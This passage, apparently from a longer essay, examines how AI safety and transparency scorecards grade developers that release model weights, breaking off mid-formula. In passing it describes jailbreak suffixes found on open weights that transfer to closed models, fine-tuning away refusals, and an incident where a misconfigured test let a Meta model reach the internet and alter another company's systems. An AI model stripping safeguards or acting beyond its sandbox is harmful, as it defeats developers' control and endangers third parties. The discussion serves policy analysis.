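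The critics had a stake in the result, since all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. BLOOM-Z is an open language model from BigScience, a large research collaboration, and the FMTI team had assessed it as Hugging Face's flagship model. After correcting what they saw as errors, the critics gave it 85 out of 100. They complained, for instance, that the team had marked it down for a lack of information about who owned the computers used to train it, although the model's documentation linked to a paper containing the answer.

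The critics' main objection was that the FMTI team had confused a model with a commercial service. A company that runs a service can say whom it has banned and how users may appeal, but a research group that publishes a file under a licence has no accounts to close and no record of who uses the model. EleutherAI identified more than ten questions that made no sense for such a project, including one on the share of applications in each sector of the economy. The FMTI team said it would give points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable for researchers to lose points because they had not denied practices that nobody had accused them of.

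That objection is convincing for BLOOM-Z but much less so for Meta and Mistral, because both offer services to the public. EleutherAI itself calls the disputed questions "totally reasonable" for a business that sells AI as a service. In 2025 the FMTI team left out non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. This spares research projects from questions that don't fit them, but it also prevents readers from comparing Meta's score with one for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes far more about its models than Meta does.

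The critics also thought the index undervalued released weights. They initially missed that it awarded a point for open weights, then acknowledged the mistake. The FMTI team told them that releasing weights helped a developer on six questions, including ones about a change log and a policy for retiring old versions. EleutherAI checked the scores and found that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of those six points. By its count, weights and training data together were worth only three points out of 100, and a project that prioritized research openness could score as low as 30.

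This complaint still applies, since open weights were still worth only one point in 2025 and some of the indirect benefits look smaller than they did. Every company now earns the point for a change log. The team has combined the questions on versions and retirement, and both Meta and DeepSeek failed the combined question despite publishing their weights. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) later passed peer review and appeared in a machine-learning journal. Peer review can catch errors of method, but it can't determine how many points a release deserves, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. A university laboratory that wants to study a model would sensibly give weights more than one point in 100, while a bank that plans to use an API might not care about them.

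The FMTI team changed several other things that EleutherAI had criticised. The critics had pointed out that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they used, and the 2025 rule on missing information covers that case. They had also accused the team of splitting single topics into several questions, and the team merged its questions on risks, limitations and trustworthiness. But it kept the question on detecting machine-generated content, which the critics considered pointless for text because no reliable method existed. Wan and colleagues attribute the rule on missing information partly to conversations with companies and don't present it as a reply to EleutherAI, but they thank Lambert, the critique's first author, for reviewing the 2025 indicators.

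Finally, the critics predicted that companies would learn to game the index. They wrote that a gun maker does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, and that a rich company can hire staff to write a document for every question. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 gives this worry some support, since nearly all of its answers followed the format of the team's examples. But those answers had content, including the model's results for seven kinds of harm, from violence to leaks of personal data, and a breakdown of what it had cost to build. Money also doesn't seem to be enough to earn a high score. Meta could afford to hire such staff, but it scored 31, less than half the 66 of AI21 Labs, a start-up.

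## The view that released weights deserve a lower safety grade

People who think that releasing weights should lower a developer's safety grade mostly object that the developer can't monitor or block misuse of downloaded copies. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool, and concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using it to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The Future of Life Institute included this episode in the evidence for its July 2026 safety grades. If the group had been running a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer could not have seen the activity or cut off access.

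### The case against release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case that developers should not, at least at first, release the weights of models capable enough to help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They expected some models to reach that level in the near future. They agreed with supporters of open models, however, that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and most AI.

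Seger and colleagues begin their argument with how easily people can remove safeguards from a downloaded model. They report that a user could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and they estimate that a graduate-level course in machine learning would teach a person enough to do it. They acknowledge that making a model more dangerous is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data and computing power.

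Released weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests when added to a prompt. The strings also worked against the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. A developer that publishes weights may therefore create a risk for its competitors as well as for itself.

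Developers can't recall model weights once they have released them. With ordinary software, openness tends to help defenders more than attackers, because someone who spots a bug can write a fix and users can install it. Seger and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Flaws in a model take longer to study than software bugs, and the fixes are often not straightforward. The developer also can't make anyone adopt a fix, and a criminal who benefits from a flaw has a good reason to keep the old version.

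Supporters of this view think developers could provide much of what people want from openness in other ways, such as by releasing a model in stages or by giving researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get. This partly answers the argument that outsiders need the weights to check a company's claims, although the company would then choose who does the checking. Limited sharing can also fail, as it did when Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and someone leaked them a week later.

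In 2023 this argument was mainly about models that did not exist yet, but by 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about safety, could apply it to existing ones. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* (2025), he observes that a company can show a system is safe by showing either that it has no dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. Companies used to rely on the first approach. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help in making biological weapons. Stein-Perlman argues that to prevent this, a company has to stop extremists both from misusing the model through its API and from getting the weights.

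A developer that publishes the weights of such a model fails the second condition. The first condition then matters little, because an extremist with a copy of the weights doesn't need the API. This reasoning seems sound for a model that has these abilities. But the four companies were describing their own most powerful models, which were closed, and their statements don't show that anything Meta or Mistral has released is equally dangerous.

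A 2026 incident at Meta illustrates how releasing weights limits a developer's ability to respond to safety problems. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an outside firm running a cybersecurity test set it up wrongly, which let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 model reach the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to the public through an API, and could still have restricted or withdrawn it at that point. Meta was also planning to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and it would not be able to restrict or withdraw that model once people had downloaded them.

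AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes a milder view. It agrees that open-weight models are harder to safeguard, because people can share and alter them without oversight, and that this makes it harder to develop strong assurances of safety. But it treats this as a problem to manage with a combination of measures, while warning that none of them offers a hard guarantee. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue similarly in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards, preparation by society and new standards could make open-weight models safer. On this view, a grader has good reason to mark down a developer that releases weights without precautions, but less reason if the developer takes them.

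Closed developers' control over misuse is also far from complete. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers evidence about a 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account eight months earlier. Some of its employees had reportedly recommended telling the police, but the company decided the account did not meet its threshold for doing so. The suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect. Keeping a model closed gives a company the chance to catch people who misuse it, and a fair safety grade would depend partly on how well the company does so.

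### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute arranged 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, and rewards for people who report faults |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, protections for users, past incidents and military use |
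| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published rules deal with severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and set out in grading sheets what each company does on each indicator. Reviewers read the evidence and give each company a single letter grade for the whole domain, rather than scoring each indicator, and can add comments. The sheets define the grades in absolute terms. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means the company has no credible assessment and serious harm is uncontrolled.

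The institute then averages twice:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

Each D is the average of the reviewers' grades for one domain, converted to grade points. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so some averages may come from fewer than seven people. Each domain counts for a sixth of the result, so the four indicators in Existential Safety together have as much influence as the ten in Information Sharing.

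Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts towards a domain's grade. A reviewer who considers it reckless to publish weights can base a company's Current Harms grade on that, while another can ignore it. The institute wants its experts to use their judgement, but acknowledges that this conflicts with consistency between reviewers. In the FMTI, by contrast, anyone can look up how many points a company earned for a release.

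### The fine-tuning indicator

The indicator that deals most directly with released weights is "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", listed under Current Harms. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes hosted fine-tuning, where customers train a model on the company's own platform and the main safety filters stay on, from full release, where users can alter the weights directly. After a full release, users may be able to disable every protection unless the developer has built in tamper-resistant safeguards.

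The grading sheet gives these entries for the nine companies. "Frontier" seems to mean each company's own most advanced model, whether or not it is among the best in the world.

| Company | Model | Frontier weights | Other models with released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Protected | None listed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Protected | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Protected | Gemma |
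| Meta | Muse Spark | Protected | Llama |
| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Protected | Grok 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Protected | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Fully released | None listed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Fully released | None listed |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Fully released | None listed |

The sheet describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral as having no tamper-resistant safeguards on their released frontier models. Meta is not in this group because it launched the closed Muse Spark about two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The sheet acknowledges Meta's years of publishing Llama only by noting that it "previously" released such models. If Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it could be in the same position as Mistral in the next edition.

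The institute's "Protected" entry means little more than that a company has not published its weights. The institute lists as a limitation that it cannot assess how much companies spend on guarding their weights, because they rarely disclose it. If a company says nothing about its policy on fine-tuning or release, the institute assumes that the public has no access. A company can therefore get a favourable entry by saying nothing, whereas in the FMTI silence usually loses it points.

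The entries also treat weaker models unevenly. The entries for Meta, xAI and Alibaba note that the companies' released models lack tamper-resistant safeguards, but those for OpenAI and Google don't mention such safeguards for gpt-oss or Gemma, which anyone can also download. A reviewer relying on the sheet alone might conclude that Gemma is harder to tamper with than Llama, but the sheet provides no evidence of that.

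A developer could in principle release its best model and still do well on this indicator by making the safeguards tamper-resistant, but none of the nine companies has done so. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no reliable way to stop users getting round a released model's safeguards. AISI's warning about hard guarantees suggests that the problem remains unsolved, so open developers can make little use of the exception for now.

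This indicator is also an odd fit for Current Harms, a domain the institute describes as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Publishing weights makes future harm easier but is not itself a harm, and the entries include no example of anyone harmed by one of these releases. Because the indicator concerns what could go wrong, it would fit better under Risk Assessment.

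The reviewers may not have considered the release of weights very important. In its summary of their comments on Current Harms, the institute discusses benchmark scores, lawsuits over deaths, sexualised images and military contracts, but not released weights. It wants a safety framework from Mistral, serious engagement with existential safety and better benchmark results, but it doesn't advise Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai to stop publishing weights. Outsiders can estimate only indirectly how much releasing weights affected Mistral's F grade.

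### Credit for private hosting

The same grading sheet counts released weights in a company's favour under its user privacy indicator. The indicator covers whether a company trains its models on what users type in unless they object, and whether its frontier weights are available for private hosting, so that users can run the model on machines they control. The Future of Life Institute says privacy is especially important in healthcare, law and government.

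By this reasoning, DeepSeek's V4 would suit a hospital better than Claude Opus 4.7 because Anthropic's entry for private hosting is "No", even though DeepSeek uses what people type into its own service to improve its models.

The private-hosting row appears to contain a mistake, since it has eight entries for nine companies. Read in column order, they are "Yes" for Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, "No" for Anthropic, and "No, but less-powerful models are open-sourced" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba. That leaves no entry for Mistral, which has released Large 3. Meta's "Yes" also contradicts the fine-tuning table, which lists the weights of Muse Spark as protected.

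The Future of Life Institute may have copied the privacy row from the previous edition without updating it. That edition, from December 2025, graded eight companies, not including Mistral, and came out before Meta launched its closed Muse Spark. Some links in the fine-tuning table are also out of date. DeepSeek's leads to its older R1 model and Z.ai's to GLM-4.6, while Mistral's leads to a page of Google search results. None of this makes the fine-tuning entries wrong. But a reviewer who used the privacy row would have given Meta credit for weights that it was keeping private, and might have given Mistral no credit for its downloadable weights.

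Even with the right entries, reviewers would have to decide how to combine the two indicators. Releasing weights is bad for safeguards and good for privacy, and the institute doesn't tell reviewers which should count for more. There is a reasonable case for either. The privacy benefit is certain but mostly goes to organisations that can afford the hardware, while the loss of safeguards could affect people who never chose to use the model.

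### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Two other safety scorecards have no category for releasing weights, though both give credit for things that are easier to do with a closed model.

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies only on their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's 65 criteria to twelve companies. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain but left the grading to its own reviewers.

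In rating how companies treat risk, SaferAI looks for containment measures, meaning security against theft of the model or against the model copying itself out of the company's control. It also looks for deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring of use. A developer that publishes a model's weights can promise these measures only for the copies it hosts itself. But Stelling and colleagues don't mention any penalty for publishing weights when they explain their method. A company could presumably earn credit for containment by promising to guard a model until it has finished testing and to keep the weights private if the results are bad.

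Meta did fairly well under this system, placing fourth of the twelve with 21 per cent, just ahead of Google DeepMind's 20 per cent. Anthropic led with only 34 per cent. Meta scored higher than Google partly because Meta's framework had more detailed commitments to monitoring after deployment, which becomes difficult once people can run a model privately. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework contains a commitment, without judging how well it would work. A company can therefore get credit for promising to monitor its models even if it can see only some of their use.

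Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), covers companies' actions as well as their documents. None of its seven categories is about whether a company releases weights. The two most relevant categories each count for 12 per cent of the total. One covers preventing catastrophic misuse of models offered through an API, and the other covers preparing to protect weights and code from the most capable government hackers. Both suit a company that intends to keep the weights of its best models private.

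As of July 2025, Meta had 0 per cent in both categories and 5 per cent overall on AI Lab Watch. Llama's open release does not necessarily explain the zeros, because xAI also got zero in both categories and its leading models were closed. About 3.9 of Meta's 5 percentage points came from the category on boosting safety research, where it scored 28 per cent and which counts for 14 per cent of the total. That category rewards, among other things, giving outside safety researchers deep access to models, which a public release would provide. Meta's openness may therefore have helped its score more than it hurt it, although the category also covers a company's own published research.

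In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. AI Lab Watch describes its category weights as largely judgement calls.

### Paperwork and the work of outsiders

Mistral's complaint that the AI Safety Index penalises open-source efforts suggests a wider objection. Scorecards check for documents and procedures that a company running a closed service would naturally have, such as an incident response plan, a customer monitoring system and a policy on when to suspend customers. They are less likely to count work such as a university laboratory finding a fault in a downloaded model and publishing a repair. An open developer could therefore benefit from a great deal of outside safety work and get little credit for it.

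Parts of the index support this objection. The Future of Life Institute records, for instance, that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after finding that it flattered users too much. Mistral could do this for its own chat service but not for downloaded copies of Large 3. Watermarking raises a similar problem, because Google's SynthID marks text by influencing which words the model picks, and anyone who runs a downloaded model controls that step and could leave it out.

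One Existential Safety indicator in the index gives companies credit for supporting outside safety work, including by providing access to models, so a reviewer could count released weights there. But the indicator covers what the company does for researchers, and the grading sheets have no obvious place for what those researchers go on to discover, which can also matter for safety. Seger and colleagues rightly cite the attack that researchers developed on Vicuna and Llama 2 as a danger of releasing weights, but the attack also revealed a weakness in closed models that their developers could then try to fix.

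The scorecards' creators concede some of this in their lists of limitations. The institute says it relies mainly on public information, cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and may undervalue hard-to-measure things such as safety culture. Stelling and colleagues warn that they may underrate a company that manages risk well but writes little down. They defend relying on documents by arguing that companies ought to publish these commitments so that outsiders can hold them to account. That is a fair answer to the complaint about paperwork, but it doesn't address the complaint about outside work. None of the limitations the institute lists is specific to open-weight models.

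Mistral is nevertheless a poor example of a company that such rules penalize unfairly, because most of what it lacks has nothing to do with whether its models are open. It could publish a whistleblowing policy, answer the institute's survey or pay people to report faults without keeping any weights private. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so, and the institute still found none in 2026. Meta published a framework while it was still releasing Llama, and SaferAI ranked Meta above Google.

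The scorecards have not yet answered the complaint about outside work well enough. The institute could list in its fine-tuning entries the faults that outside researchers have found in each released model, and say whether the developer fixed them in the next version. Reviewers who think release is reckless could still give a low grade, but they would have evidence of its benefits as well as its dangers.

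## The view that a release should be judged by the model's capability and the risk it adds

A third view is that releasing weights is neither a merit nor a fault in itself, and that raters should grade how the developer reached its decision. They would check whether the developer found out what the model could do if misused, and how much harm the release might enable beyond what people could already do. A rating that always rewards or always punishes open weights treats a small translation model the same as one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Seger and colleagues came close to this view in 2023, objecting only to the release of highly capable models.

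### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing it, based on threat modelling in computer security. At least four of its 25 authors had signed Mozilla's statement in favour of openness, so the group was not neutral, but a critic of open release could follow the same steps.

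Spear phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to its victim, is a convenient case to work through.

1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor names the misuse, the people who might commit it and their resources. Here, scammers with little skill download a model, plan the campaign themselves and leave the writing to the model.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Scammers sent such emails long before language models existed, so the assessor needs to know how often they succeed and how much they cost their victims.
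3. **Examine the existing defences.** Email services and operating systems already filter out phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The assessor compares what scammers can do with the open model and without it. The alternative might be writing by hand, or using a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail.
5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Email services might build better filters, perhaps with the help of the same models.
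6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One assumption might be that filters will keep up. Another might be that writing the emails was ever the expensive part of the scam.

Some invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the filters and on the choice of comparison. The number of extra victims is:

extra victims = (E₁ − E₀) × p × s

E₁ is the number of emails a gang sends with the open model, and E₀ is the number it would send otherwise. A share p of the emails get past the filters, and a share s of those fool the recipient. Suppose the gang can write 1,000 emails a month by hand or 20,000 with the model, 5 per cent get past the filters, and 4 per cent of those fool the recipient. The model then raises the number of victims from 2 to 40, an increase of 38. But if the gang could already have got 15,000 emails out of a closed model by disguising its requests, it would have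 had 30 victims anyway, and the release adds only 10. If email services then improve their filters so that only 0.5 per cent get through, the release adds one. A campaigner could therefore honestly report 38 extra victims and the developer only one, if they made different assumptions about closed models and filters.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Hazell's *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2023) described the threat clearly but contained little on how well existing filters work, and nothing on how open models would help scammers get round them. Kapoor and colleagues had similar criticisms of Seger and colleagues' cybersecurity argument, which did not compare open models with web searches or with closed models that users had tricked. They stress that an incomplete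 study may still be right, but it isn't enough by itself to show that open models add risk.

They also did their own preliminary assessments of two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders can use the models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable added risk and demonstrated harm. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models can run on a phone or laptop.

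These image models could not help anyone build a weapon, but their release did more demonstrable harm than the release of many stronger language models. This is a problem for the view that a release should be judged mainly by the model's capability. A rater who checked only for catastrophic abilities would miss this harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh added risks against added benefits, so it can't determine whether a developer should release a model. They note that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and that they chose not to consider scenarios in which AI takes over.

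### Policy in the United States and Europe

The US government adopted similar reasoning in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked for comments on open models, published its report that July. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for emerging risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems". Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the agency used a "marginal risk analysis", meaning it looked only at the risks specific to open weights, not at those of AI in general.

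The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, and it did not conclude that open weights would always be safe. According to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, collecting evidence could include compulsory audits and disclosures, where appropriate, for both open and closed models. The agency's advice not to restrict weights applied to the models of mid-2024, and today's models are much more capable.

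American debate has since turned more towards competition with China. Özcan and colleagues write that Washington sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, in an essay that August, presented Meta's open models as an answer to those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged Washington to support American efforts. Competition with China may be a good reason for a government to want open models, but it doesn't change how much risk a particular release adds.

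Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but only if they pose no systemic risk, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A model that poses such a risk has to meet all the requirements, whatever its licence. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover and can require an assessment before release. Meta has refused to sign the code of practice that goes with these rules.

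The European rule depends on the risk of the model itself, while the NTIA considered how much risk open weights add. A powerful model that resembles others already available for download could therefore lose the European exemption even if its release added very little risk.

### Meta's rules for releasing weights

In July 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources, without giving specifics. Meta had published more specific rules that February. Its Frontier AI Framework based risk thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. The instruction at the high threshold was "Do not release", and at the critical threshold it was to stop development.

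Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced those rules in April 2026. A model now reaches the high threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. Under the old wording, it had to be the essential, controlling factor. More models should therefore reach the threshold, but the instruction for them is now "Deploy with mitigations", so Meta may deploy them once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

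Meta says these safeguards must withstand realistic attackers. For a closed model, that means people trying to trick it through an API. For an open-weight release, Meta also considers attackers who can train the model further, and it promises to estimate the model's maximum capabilities by training it on dangerous subjects. Under a strict reading, Meta could not release the weights of any high-risk model for now, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. This is much less obvious from the new wording than it was from the old wording, "Do not release."

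Some of the thresholds are specific enough for outsiders to check. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives a model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. A model that does better gets harder tests and could reach the high threshold by, for example, breaking into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

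Meta limits the framework to outcomes that are "net new", meaning that people could not cause them with existing tools without general-purpose AI. The outcomes must also be catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Sexual images made from photographs of real people would probably fall outside these limits. Meta says it deals with other serious harms through separate processes.

Meta's actions in 2026 broadly fit a policy of deciding model by model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta wanted to ensure the open versions of its new models did not "add new levels of safety risk". CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark on 15 October, six months after launching the series as closed. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. TechCentral.ie reports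 that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's model development, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision to keep it closed reflects caution and how much reflects commercial interest.

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before it released the models' weights in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a level of serious danger, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

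To answer them, OpenAI trained versions of the model for harmful purposes, kept them private and compared their results with those of other models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level. OpenAI also judged the release unlikely to advance open models' biological abilities significantly, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

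Asking both questions helps a company avoid two different mistakes. If it asked only whether a model reached the High level, it might release one just below that level that was far ahead of every other open model. A company that only compared its model with other open models might release a dangerous one because a competitor had already done so.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its testing, within limits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, though the tally in METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) comes to eight. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. The exception was a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but would not show them to METR or explain the reasoning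 behind them.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. It could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. This was still more scrutiny than some competitors offered. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

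### What a rater would check

On this view, a safety scorecard could replace a general penalty for open weights with an indicator that rates the decision to release a model. The examples of Meta and OpenAI suggest what the indicator might cover.

| What a rater would check | Meta's 2026 framework | OpenAI's gpt-oss decision |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer test the model in the form an attacker could give it? | Promises further training in dangerous subjects before an open release | Trained versions for biological and cyber misuse |
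| Who could stop the release? | The Chief AI Officer, or a director who works under that officer | An internal group reviewed the tests; METR did not assess the release itself |
| What result would have stopped it? | High risk that safeguards fail to reduce; some test scores published | High capability; thresholds kept private |
| What did the developer compare the model with? | A world without general-purpose AI, and a group of similar models | Other open and closed models |

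A good indicator would give more credit for the decision in the OpenAI column, which OpenAI has already made, than for the promises in the Meta column. Meta lists a move from closed to open release as a reason to update its published risk report on a model, so a rater could check whether Meta updated the report for Muse Spark.

Both companies have weak checks on releases, because the people who could stop one work for the company that wants to publish. Meta may improve on this. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg's August essay included a new independent board structure for model releases. A rater would need to know whether that board can block a release or only advise on it.

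Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that developers of open models state which safety measures they have taken themselves and which they leave to the people who build on the model. A rater could check whether a developer has done this. The statement would take little work to provide, and it would be useful to a hospital or bank that might otherwise assume someone else had installed the filters.

The amount of testing should depend on the model. Requiring a start-up to spend months testing for biological weapons risks would make little sense if its model is much less capable than those anyone can already download. The AI Safety Index partly allows for this by separating frontier models from lesser ones, but one company's frontier model may be weaker than another's second-best. Mistral would probably still do badly on the new indicator because it has no published safety framework. But it would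 lose credit for failing to explain its decisions, and could regain it by explaining them while continuing to publish weights.

### The difficulty of measuring risk beforehand

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows how much risk a release adds until people have used the model for a while, and by then the developer can't take it back. Meta, for instance, tests a model with the tools available at the time, but people may build better ones a year later. The testing of gpt-oss also left out some attackers. METR was not asked to consider what would happen if someone made the model more dangerous using a bigger budget than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights.

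One reply is that a rater can grade the quality of the developer's work without knowing whether its forecast will come true. Testing a version of the model that the developer has deliberately made more dangerous also leaves some margin for error. And a company can offer a model through an API before publishing the weights, as Meta did with the Muse Spark series, and learn from how people misuse it. This evidence is incomplete, because the most careful criminals may wait until they can download the weights.

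These replies justify an indicator, but they don't settle what a developer should do when the evidence is poor. The NTIA preferred to wait for evidence of harm before restricting anything, while Seger and colleagues would hold back the most capable models until someone had shown them to be safe. The right default surely depends on the harm. Waiting for evidence makes sense when the risk is more spam, which email services can respond to, but much less sense when the risk is an epidemic.

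### Small risks that accumulate

The other serious objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose open models become dangerous at 100 on some scale of biological ability, and the best one available scores 60. If each developer may release a model up to five points better than the best so far, eight releases are enough to reach 100, and every developer can truthfully say that it added little. Özcan and colleagues make a similar point about gpt-oss when they call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a "moving target".

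OpenAI's findings show how this could happen. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, its paper on the tests, concludes that gpt-oss may slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models without substantially advancing them. The next developer can then count gpt-oss among the existing models in its comparison.

Defenders of the marginal approach can answer that if equally capable models are already available, withholding one more prevents very little. This is true of exact equivalents, but a new model may be cheaper to run or easier to use and so reach more people. A fixed limit is better because it doesn't shift with other companies' releases. OpenAI's High threshold does not rise when a competitor publishes a stronger model, unless OpenAI raises it. Other companies' AI releases don't shift the baseline in Meta's "net new" test either, because that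 baseline is what people could do without general-purpose AI.

A fixed limit works only if outsiders can see it and developers keep to it. OpenAI has not published its threshold for biology, and Meta rewrote its rules 14 months after publishing them. A rater could avoid these problems by choosing its own baseline, such as what a person with a web browser could do in 2022, and measuring every company's releases against it each year.

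## Whether releasing weights makes a developer transparent

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders learn a lot about the model, but much less about the company and how it built the model. In the 2025 FMTI, the three best-known open-weight developers scored below the average for closed ones.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

A downloaded model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, whose names and dimensions show how many layers the model has and how big each one is. Anyone with the files for Llama 4 can check Meta's statement that the Scout version has 109 billion weights and the Maverick version 400 billion. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights (17 billion in each) to produce any given piece of text. The files also show that Scout has 16 experts and Maverick has 128.

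Outsiders can also run whatever tests they like. When the FMTI team asked how much time and computing power Llama 4 needs to produce text, Meta replied that the weights were available and "any developer can benchmark inference". Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows that this answer earned no point, which is reasonable because the index scores what a company discloses. But people can measure the speed themselves, as Meta said, and a measurement on their own hardware would probably be more useful to them than a figure from Meta.

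The training data is harder to study. A researcher can give the model the first half of a newspaper article and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A long exact match is good evidence that the article was in the training data. If the model doesn't reproduce it, the article may still have been there, because models don't memorise most of what they train on. The test also can't show who sold the article to the developer or for how much.

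With computing power, the weights supply half the answer. A common rule of thumb for the cost of a training run is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

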